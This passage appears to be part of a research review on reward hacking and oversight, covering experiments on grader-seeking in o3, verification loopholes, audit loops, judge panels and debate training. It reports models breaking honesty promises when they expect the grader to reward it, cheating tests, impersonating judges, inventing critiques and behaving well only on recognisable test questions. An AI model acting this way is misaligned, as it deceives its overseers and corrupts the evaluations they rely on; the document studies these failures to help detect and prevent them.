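1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how often each showed the behaviour.

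If the model follows the grader, the behaviour will be more common in the copy trained on documents in which the grader rewards it. The documents had to describe both the grader's and the users' preferences because a model trained only on the grader's might infer that users wanted the same thing. The researchers put this information in training documents instead of the prompt because a model may treat a prompt that describes a grader's preference as a test.

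The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which of these each model had been trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and breaking the promise let it complete a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

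| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest when it believed honesty would benefit it, and rarely otherwise. A developer who tested it only under the second belief would have seen a broken promise in one run out of eleven.

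The same trend appeared for matters of style that have no right answer, such as which quotation marks to use. On average over 14 sets of programming tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership as training continued. Its choices between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Learning to cheat on particular tests had apparently made the model more responsive to graders' preferences in general.

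These results come from programming tasks and, in o3's case, from a single run without safety training, so released models may behave differently. As a side effect, both sets of fictional documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they mention honesty so often.

Other research suggests that models that learn to cheat graders can also misbehave in other situations. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier studies, including one by MacDiarmid and colleagues from 2025, in which training on open reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour in situations unlike the training. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. One remedy, *inoculation prompting*, gives the model permission during training to do what the flawed reward encourages, so that cheating is no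 longer disobedient. According to Højmark and colleagues, it helps only partly.

Reward-seeking explains why good behaviour on checkable tasks is weak evidence of how a model will behave on uncheckable ones. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be one that does what its developers intend or one that does what it expects the grader to reward. On tasks with a reliable check, both kinds of model give the same answers. A thousand good answers therefore show that the model is competent and doesn't cheat crudely, but leave the odds between the two kinds at one to one.

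On the question about diet and heart attacks, a model that aims at the true answer would say that the evidence is weak. A reward-seeking model would give the confident answer if it expected a hurried doctor to do the grading. When a reward-seeking model expects no grading, its past record is little help in predicting what it will do.

Correcting misbehaviour as it appears may not resolve this, because training might only teach the model where its behaviour is graded instead of changing its goals. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence for this from an experiment in which alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

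### Closing loopholes

Developers can make a check harder to game by adding tests, keeping the tests out of the agent's reach, and varying them so that a policy can't learn which cases they cover. These measures reduce the number of hacks the policy finds by chance early in training, which determined whether correctness rose or fell in Moya and colleagues' simulations.

It is less clear whether closing loopholes can keep up with more capable models. If one attempt in 100,000 comes across a loophole, a training run of a million attempts will do so about ten times. Closing nine tenths of the loopholes would reduce that to about one. But a run ten times as long would bring it back to ten, and a policy that searches more effectively could do the same without a longer run. Longer tasks with more tools also create new loopholes, and developers can close a loophole only after someone recognizes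 it as one.

This argument is strongest for the distant future. Today's cheating rates still depend heavily on ordinary mistakes that developers can fix. The model that set off AISI's security alert had an impossible task, so it could not succeed honestly. Developers could let a model report that a task is impossible and reward the report if someone confirms it. The low rates of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models suggest that existing countermeasures work on the kinds of cheating in Gray Swan's scenarios. But in Kouremetis's experiment, strict instructions moved some of the cheating elsewhere, as one would expect if each measure blocks only some ways of cheating.

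### Adding demonstrations to the check

A check can also change along with the policy. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine a verifiable reward with examples of good work. They train a second model, the *discriminator*, to tell the policy's answers from the examples. The reward is

(1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × D

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is one of the examples. An answer has to pass and also look like the demonstrated work.

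With a perfect discriminator, D for a kind of answer is its share of the examples divided by the sum of that share and its share of the policy's answers. If hacks are 10 percent of the examples and 90 percent of the policy's passing answers, a hack gets 0.1 and an honest solution gets 0.9. A hack therefore loses its value as it becomes common among the policy's answers, without anyone having to identify it.

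The researchers tested this on arithmetic puzzles in which the policy could pass by altering the test instead of solving the puzzle. With the ordinary verifiable reward, more than 96 percent of its answers were hacks, and a KL penalty didn't prevent this. When they added the discriminator, hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1 percent. True accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent, nearly as high as when they trained on the true reward. Training on the discriminator alone produced little hacking but also little improvement, so the policy needed both signals.

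The examples for this test came from OpenAI's o4-mini rather than people, and 10 percent of them were hacks. In theory, training stops discouraging hacks once they also make up 10 percent of the policy's answers, because the discriminator then gives hacks and other answers the same score, 0.5. The policy's hack rate ended well below 10 percent, but a developer can't count on this, and bad examples could teach the discriminator to favour bad work.

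The researchers did use human examples for repairing faulty programs. Accuracy rose from 50 to 65 percent, about as much as with the verifiable reward alone, and the repairs stayed small, like those people make. Without the discriminator, the policy tended to rewrite whole programs. In story writing, an AI judge supplied the other part of the reward. When the policy was trained without the discriminator, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about a tenth of human stories.

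Resemblance to human work is itself a proxy, and it can penalize a good solution that no person would have thought of. The discriminator can also base its judgments on superficial differences. When it was given whole stories instead of summaries, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. The method also needs someone to produce good examples, which are hardest to produce for questions where people can't tell whether an answer is right.

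## How can a few trustworthy judgements detect and correct drift?

Even where nobody can supply good examples in quantity, developers can sometimes get trustworthy verdicts on a small number of answers, for instance from a specialist who spends hours on each one. A few hundred verdicts are far too few to train on directly, but they can show whether the proxy still tracks quality, and a few thousand can help to repair it. The procedure is a loop:

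1. Train the policy against the proxy for a limited number of steps.
2. Have the current policy answer a random sample of questions.
3. Have the trusted source judge those answers.
4. If their average score hasn't fallen, return to step 1. If it has, stop.
5. Use the judgments to correct the proxy, either by rewriting its instructions or by retraining it.
6. Continue training against the corrected proxy.

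True quality usually rises before it falls, so a developer who audits often enough can stop training near the peak without predicting where it will be. Warning signs that take less effort to check, such as the self-internalization gap, can help the developer decide when to audit next.

### Why the answers must come from the current policy

Ye and Benton, who tested this loop, derive an approximation for what one training step does to the expert's score:

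change in expert score ≈ η · average(A × R)

Here η is the step size, R is the expert's score for an answer, and A is the answer's proxy score minus the average proxy score for its question. The change is positive when the proxy and the expert tend to favour the same answers. The formula averages over the policy's current answers, so agreement on earlier answers doesn't affect the result.

If a proxy rewards invented citations and 2 percent of the policy's answers contain them at the start of training, the proxy scores only those 2 percent wrongly. Training makes such answers more common, and once they reach 60 percent, the proxy scores most answers wrongly. An auditor who rechecked the original answers would still find the proxy right 98 percent of the time.

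Ye and Benton found evidence of this when they retrained a policy from scratch with each of the proxies from three successive rounds of the loop. On answers close to the starting policy's, all three proxies agreed with the expert about equally well. But only the second- and third-round proxies produced a policy as good as one trained directly on the expert's scores. The first-round proxy was trained only on the starting policy's answers. The later ones were also trained on more answers in total, which may explain part of the difference.

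The approximation can't replace the audits, because in Ye and Benton's runs it mostly predicted improvement even while the expert's score was falling. They suggest that quality can collapse much more suddenly than it improves, for example when answers become incoherent or far too long.

### Short stories and research plans

Ye and Benton trained two policies. One was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. The other was Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote plans for the best first experiment on a proposed alignment research project, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both cases the proxy judge was the same model as the policy, so it was much weaker than the expert.

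Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows how much of that gain each method recovered and how many times fewer expert judgments it needed.

| Proxy judge | Stories | Research plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak model, unchanged | 8% | 39% |
| Weak model with updated instructions | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
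| Weak model fine-tuned on smaller sets of expert critiques | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Weak model fine-tuned on the largest set | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Even the figures in the first row depended on audits, because Ye and Benton used the last checkpoint before the expert's score began to fall.

Updating the instructions meant giving the weak judge a new rubric or examples of the expert's grading. For stories, nearly all the benefit of new rubrics came from the first one. For research plans, new rubrics did no better than leaving the judge unchanged. Most of the expert's judgments went into checking for overoptimization and choosing between candidate instructions. Picking difficult or disputed answers for the expert to judge worked no better than picking answers at random.

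Fine-tuning the judge's parameters worked much better but needed a first batch of 3,000 to 20,000 graded answers. With too few, the judge agreed with the expert less than it had before fine-tuning. Correcting a proxy therefore takes many more judgments than detecting that it has failed.

### Written feedback and late correction

The expert wrote a critique of each answer before scoring it. When Ye and Benton fine-tuned a judge for stories on the scores alone, using as much data as the version with the most data, the policy overoptimized within 200 steps in every round. A judge fine-tuned on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both.

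Unlike a critique, a score of 55 doesn't show whether the plot or the prose was at fault. A judge trained on such scores can learn to predict them from anything that correlates with them, such as length, and a model trained against that judge then exploits the correlation. However, the score-only judge gave its number directly, while the others wrote a critique first. Some of their advantage may come from reasoning before scoring, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the benefit of learning from critiques.

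Drift was hard to correct late in training. After 350 steps on stories, judges with fresh instructions generally agreed with the expert less than judges had at the start. Ye and Benton also found it hard to reverse the damage to the policy itself. One likely reason is that training narrows the range of answers a policy gives. Once the policy rarely writes a good story, even an accurate judge has few to reward.

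*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found the same problem in a 410-million-parameter policy trained for four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of the latest policy's answers. The best approach was to train each new proxy reward model on the labels from every round so far and restart the policy from its original state. Policies that continued from where the previous round ended could not recover after overoptimizing twice, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

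Continuing training probably worked so much worse here than in Ye and Benton's fine-tuning experiments because these runs had a fixed length and no audits to stop them. Restarting loses some progress, but it also removes the bad behavior, and the improved proxy keeps what it learned from that behavior.

Gao and colleagues predicted that new comparisons would move the peak further out with every stage, but Wolf and colleagues found that the gains faded after about three rounds and that some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

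Both studies used an AI model as the trusted source in place of human experts. This matters a lot for research plans, because AI models predicted researchers' preferences poorly in *TASTE*. Recovering 100 percent of the gap means writing plans that Opus 4.5 rates highly. Human experts might rate them differently, and their verdicts would probably be noisier. Ye and Benton also tried only two tasks, with one or two runs per method.

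### The true answer on one prompt in a hundred

Developers can mix a few trustworthy rewards into training instead of pausing it for audits. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The policy also served as the evaluator. It was given each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", without an answer key, and assigned a probability to "Yes". The reward was the logarithm of that probability.

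At first, accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, nearly matching that of a policy trained with the answer key. But when Rentschler and Roberts extended the training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

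They then included the true answer in the evaluator's instructions for a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when the share was 10 percent and declined only slightly when it was 1 percent.

The logarithm may help explain why so few were enough. Suppose a stock phrase raises the probability of "Yes" for a wrong answer to 0.99, while an honest right answer gets 0.95. The wrong answer's reward is then higher by ln(0.99/0.95), or about 0.04. An evaluator that has the true answer might give the wrong one a probability of only 0.001, a loss of about 6.9. If this happens on one problem in a hundred, the average loss is about 0.07 per problem, which is more than the gain. Rentschler and Roberts didn't test this explanation.

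The policy couldn't tell which problems came with a true answer, and those problems were otherwise like the rest. Research questions with known answers may differ noticeably from open ones, so a policy could learn to be careful only on those with known answers. The task was also unusually favourable because every answer was a whole number, which an evaluator can easily compare with the true answer. Knowing the right conclusion of a research plan would not make the plan easy to grade.

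### How many judgments an audit needs

If an auditor marks each answer right or wrong, a standard formula gives the number of answers to judge at each checkpoint:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies before and after the fall. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 70 to 60 percent:

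n = 7.84 · (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 350

| Fall in accuracy | Judged answers per checkpoint | Expert time at ten minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% → 50% | about 90 | 15 hours |
| 70% → 60% | about 350 | 59 hours |
| 70% → 65% | about 1,370 | 229 hours |

To detect a fall in accuracy half as large, an audit needs roughly four times as many judgements. It needs fewer if it asks the same questions at both checkpoints. If 15 percent of the answers change from right to wrong and 5 percent from wrong to right, about 150 questions are enough. But the policy must not train on those questions between the checkpoints.

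Frequent audits also produce false alarms. Each comparison has a 2.5 percent chance of showing a statistically significant fall when none occurred, so the chance of at least one false alarm over ten checkpoints can reach about 22 percent. A developer can require stronger evidence each time, but must then judge more answers.

Ye and Benton used only about 100 expert scores per check. A check that small could miss a gradual decline, even though a score from 0 to 100 can carry more information than a verdict of right or wrong.

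An AI auditor is cheaper but doesn't remove the need for trustworthy labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can reduce the number of true labels required by at most half. At best, such a judge would reduce the 350 answers that need true labels to 175.

### When the auditor shares the proxy's bias

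Auditors who make random mistakes need larger samples. Suppose an auditor accepts 95 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. When the model's accuracy falls from 70 to 60 percent, the auditor's approval rate falls from 72.5 to 65 percent. Detecting this smaller fall takes about 600 judged answers.

An auditor bias in the same direction as the proxy's is much worse. Training on the proxy teaches the policy to give the kinds of wrong answer that the proxy overrates, and an auditor with the same bias overrates them too. If accuracy falls by ten points while the auditor's false acceptance rate rises from 20 to about 39 percent, approval stays at 72.5 percent, and no number of that auditor's judgments will reveal the fall. The A/B test of the GPT-4o update had this weakness.

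Developers can correct for a judge's errors if they know how often it accepts right and wrong answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes these rates in its estimate of accuracy and lets them vary between kinds of answer. However, developers have to measure the rates on the policy's current answers, using a more trustworthy source.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If three judges score an answer 8, 8 and 9, its quality may be about 8, or it may be 5, with all three judges overrating it by about three points. The scores, and therefore the disagreement among the judges, are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the panel.

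That outside source can also mislead. If it underrates an answer by chance, every judge on the panel seems to have overrated it, so the source's noise looks like an error the panel shares. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside sources with independent errors solve this problem. They recommend sources of different kinds, such as a program that checks results exactly and a separate judge, because two similar language models would probably share errors.

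### Consistency across related questions

People can detect some mistakes without an answer key. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests models with related questions whose answers must obey a simple rule. If the answers break the rule, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning, provided castling is impossible. Yet doing so changed the program's estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. Such large errors were rare, but a search aimed at finding them found up to nine times more than random sampling did.

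The same method exposed errors in forecasts and legal decisions. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 1, but GPT-4's missed that total by more than 0.2 on 10.9 percent of question pairs. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5-turbo recommended bail only after the researchers had made the defendant's criminal record worse.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60 percent chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if its party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. Across the models tested, scores on a check of conditional probabilities correlated with the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, at 0.92 on one set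 of questions and 0.71 on another. Other checks had little or no relation to accuracy, and part of the correlation arose because stronger models were both more consistent and more accurate.

Consistency works much better as a test than as a reward. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but it didn't reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate. A forecaster can pass several of the consistency checks perfectly by answering 50 percent to every question.

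*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a simple example of a consistent model that is wrong. A model judges two claims separately, first that 61 is less than 72 and then that 61 is more than 72. If it accepts both, it has contradicted itself, and a checker can detect this without knowing any arithmetic. If it accepts only the second, it is wrong, but the checker finds no contradiction. Training a model to avoid contradictions can therefore hide errors that the checker would otherwise have caught.

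### Disagreement between judges

Developers can also compare independently built judges and send the answers they disagree about to an expert. This works only as far as the judges make different mistakes. If each of two judges accepts a share p of false claims, and their mistakes have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

If two judges each accept 20 percent of false claims (p = 0.2) and their errors are independent, both will accept 4 percent of false claims. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 9.8 percent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2 percent, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each judge's error rate to 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent. Making the judges more accurate can therefore help more than making their errors less correlated.

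Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in practice when they compared 15 open models. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, choosing judges from different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, shared acceptance rose slightly.

Adding more judges doesn't help much either. For k judges with average correlation ρ, the panel is worth about

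k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the standard. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the questions, where independent errors would have produced less than one such question in the whole set. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91 percent of the time. Many of the questions were ones on which people disagree, so the overlap may be smaller where answers are clear-cut.

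Models may share more errors as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between more accurate models, and between models from the same developer. Using a different type of judge may not solve the problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model.

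Large panels of similar judges can also create false confidence. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones, although averaging their verdicts cuts random noise by about 70 percent. The averaged verdict looks precise but is almost as biased as a single evaluator's. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, though disagreement is a good reason to investigate it.

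### Planted questions

A developer can mix questions with known answers into a set of questions whose answers nobody can check. Suitable questions include forecasts whose outcomes are now known, programs with deliberately inserted bugs, and problems that someone solved at great expense but never published. If accuracy falls on the planted questions, the developer has a reason to stop training. By the earlier calculation, about 90 planted questions per checkpoint are enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 70 to 50 percent.

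The developer can also test the judge by planting answers known to be wrong. If the judge accepts 60 out of 200, its false acceptance rate on that kind of answer is about 30 percent. The planted mistakes need to resemble the ones the policy currently makes, since a judge that catches crude errors may still miss polished ones.

These tests lose their value if the policy can recognize them. A diet question that a published trial has answered may only test whether the policy remembers the trial. Questions with known answers also tend to be older, easier or more neatly worded. A reward-seeking policy could recognize them, answer them correctly, and tell graders what they want to hear on the rest. Fable 5.2 similarly cheated less when its instructions mentioned a benchmark. Rentschler and Roberts's experiment avoided this problem by including the true answer only in the evaluator's instructions.

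### When nobody can judge even a few

The main objection to these methods is that they need trustworthy judgements, which are missing on the hardest tasks. Ye and Benton limit their method to fields where experts can still judge at least a small number of answers well. If the experts have a systematic blind spot, the loop trains the proxy to reproduce their mistakes more closely. The policy then learns to exploit those mistakes, and the developer finds nothing wrong in any audit.

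One reply is that judging fewer answers leaves much more time for each. Grading 100,000 answers for ten minutes each takes as long as grading 5,000 for more than three hours each, or 350 for nearly 48 hours each. In the diet example, an hour was enough for a doctor to find the flaw in the confident answer. This reply is strong when experts lack time, as is probably the case in much professional work. It is weaker when they lack understanding, since people can miss serious errors even with no time limit.

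Trusted judgements can also come from outcomes rather than from a person reading the answer. A developer can run a few of the proposed experiments or wait for a few forecasts to resolve. Outcomes that are too slow or expensive to use as the reward for every answer may still be available for a few hundred. They are less likely than a second reader's judgements to share the proxy's bias towards confident writing.

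Consistency checks need even fewer trusted judgements, because a contradiction proves an error even on questions that no expert can answer. But they can reveal only errors and cannot show that an answer is correct. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests on three datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but shared contradictions were enough to prove only 2 to 11 percent of the claims false.

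These replies cover much of the practical problem, but not conceptual questions that have no early outcome and that experts misjudge even after long study. An auditor needs help finding the flaw in answers to those questions.

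## Can debate help a weaker judge reward a stronger model?

One way to help a weaker judge is to reward a second AI model for finding the flaw in an answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models on a game in which two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

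Suppose a model claims there are 78,600 prime numbers below one million, when there are really 78,498. The judge can't count them all, so the opponent asks the model how many lie in each half of the range. The two figures have to add up to 78,600, so at least one of them is also wrong. The opponent picks that half and asks again. After about twenty halvings, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

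Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge with limited computing power can normally check only answers that come with a short proof. With debate, the same judge could settle any problem in a much larger class called PSPACE, which includes working out perfect play in many board games. This result assumes that both debaters play perfectly.

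"AI Safety via Debate" describes a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, the judge was right 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. This judge lacked information, though. A judge that sees everything but doesn't understand it is a harder case.

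### One exchange and its rewards

In the version that researchers now train, one model (the *solver*) writes a solution and another (the *critic*) attacks it. For example, the solver might be asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 4 nor 6. It adds the 250 multiples of 4 to the 166 multiples of 6. To avoid counting some numbers twice, it subtracts the 41 multiples of 24, which leaves 375. Its answer is 1,000 − 375 = 625.

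The critic replies that 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but not by 24, so the solution counts 12 twice. A judge who would have missed the mistake can confirm this in a few seconds. The solver should have subtracted the 83 multiples of 12, which gives 667.

Suppose the judge votes eight times. The solver's reward r is the share of votes that accept its answer, and the critic gets 1 − r. With invented votes:

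| Solver's answer | r without a critic | r with a critic | Critic's reward, 1 − r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 625 (wrong) | 6/8 = 0.75 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 667 (right) | 7/8 = 0.875 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.25 |

The critic increases the advantage of the right answer, which drives training, from 0.125 to 0.625. But the critic's reward is 1 − r even when the answer is right, so it gets a higher reward for inventing a fault than for reporting none.

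### Training against a frozen judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used these rewards at Google DeepMind to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model played both solver and critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they kept unchanged. On its own, the judge could solve about 67 percent of the held-out problems. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

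The solver and the critic could both reason privately before writing, and the judge saw only the finished texts. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that trained on it directly. The table gives the highest accuracy each method reached on held-out problems:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
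| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The performance gap recovered is the critic's gain divided by the gain from switching to the answer key:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

A gain of 2.1 points is small, and the comparison is based on only three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9 percent, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent.

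The results after the peak matter more. Without the critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. With it, accuracy stayed close to its peak for many more training steps, and the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before. A developer without an answer key needs frequent audits to stop training near a brief peak, but has a wide margin for error when accuracy stays high for longer.

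The solver also behaved differently without a critic. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its answers contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With the critic, the solver still relied on shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the other tricks.

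Besides adding a critic, the researchers used a quarter of the learning rate in the debate runs, for stability, and only about half of each batch trained the solver's answers. Slower learning may explain some of the delay in reward hacking, but probably not all of it. When the researchers matched solvers and critics from different stages of a debate run, neither side improved consistently after about 40 percent of the run. The solver therefore seems to have stabilized, rather than merely being slow to find the judge's weaknesses.

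Simpler remedies didn't work. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, and making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered the peak. In preliminary tests, using an untrained critic worked no better than using none, which suggests that the critic has to improve along with the solver.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then handicapped the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its evaluation to under fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the solver hacked this judge even faster. Adding a critique helped, and letting the solver answer the critique helped further, though the solver's reply did not help the normal judge. With both the critique and the reply, training with the handicapped judge produced a policy nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal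 judge and a critique.

This is encouraging for cases where the judge can't work out the answer alone, but the transcripts are less encouraging. When the judge was handicapped, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or accused the solver of misreading the question. In the extra round, the solver replied in capital letters and made accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it did after a critique alone.

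The rewards also overrode the models' instructions. When the prompt told the solver to give wrong answers, training brought its peak accuracy back to about the usual level for each method. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training the critic often did, but by the end it rarely conceded, because conceding earned it almost no reward.

### When the critic fools the judge

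The good results depended on limiting each critique to 50 to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks, the judge favoured them for their length, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add in a blog post about the research, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models leads to a hacked judge by default, unless developers restrict the players. The word limit has a drawback, because some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain.

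Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic. After training, developers keep only the solver's first answer, so the critic may exaggerate as long as the solver learns to be right. This depends on right answers still earning more reward than wrong ones. If false attacks cut the acceptance of right answers from 90 to 50 percent and of wrong answers from 60 to 20, right answers keep their 30-point advantage and training still favours them. If the critic wins almost every time, both rates approach zero and the advantage disappears, which would explain the collapse.

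Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge became less reliable as training went on. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model trained in that experiment could already solve most of the problems in the easier dataset it trained on. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which weakened it artificially. Their own experiment used harder problems and more capable models, which still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticize solutions.

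This explanation is plausible, because when most answers are right, a critic has few real faults to find and can win only by inventing some. But the experiments differ in several ways, and Kenton and colleagues' critic also fooled the judge when it could write at length. The results are therefore more alike than they first appear, since the critic learned to persuade in both experiments and the word limit kept this from doing much harm in one of them.

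The judge may be the bottleneck. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using true labels. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic could evidently recognize many errors that it couldn't get the judge to accept.

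### When a critic's opinion is useful

Elasky and colleagues measured how well weaker models judged the answers of stronger ones, without any training. In their version of debate, the critic could agree or disagree with the solver. They compared it with *consultancy*, in which the solver argues for its own answer and nobody replies. The gains in the table are in macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong answers so that a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of its correct verdicts.

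| Solver and critic / judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
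| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two differences are within the noise, and a simpler prompt for the judge reduced the first gain to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairings, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while it rejected right answers about as often as before. Reducing false acceptances is more valuable for training than reducing false rejections, because accepting a wrong answer reinforces it.

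Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Neither condition held in the two failures, so the study can't show whether one alone would be enough. Elasky and colleagues treat this rule as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. Every model they tested, including those in the two failed pairings, was better at checking answers than at producing them, so the third section's argument that checking is easier than producing didn't predict where debate would help.

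Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. A judge that saw only the solution and the critic's first statement agreed with one that read the full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Kenton and colleagues' handicapped judge did benefit from an extra round, but that was during training, when the critic was learning to mislead and the solver needed a chance to reply. Elasky and colleagues' critics had no such training.

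*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added three mathematics pairings and reported that debate beat consultancy in five of eight pairings overall. Debate beat a judge that saw only the answer, with nobody arguing for it, by more than a point in only four of the eight. With gpt-oss on mathematics, debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682, but the answer-only judge scored 0.750. In that pairing, the solver's arguments had misled the judge, and the critic only offset that effect.

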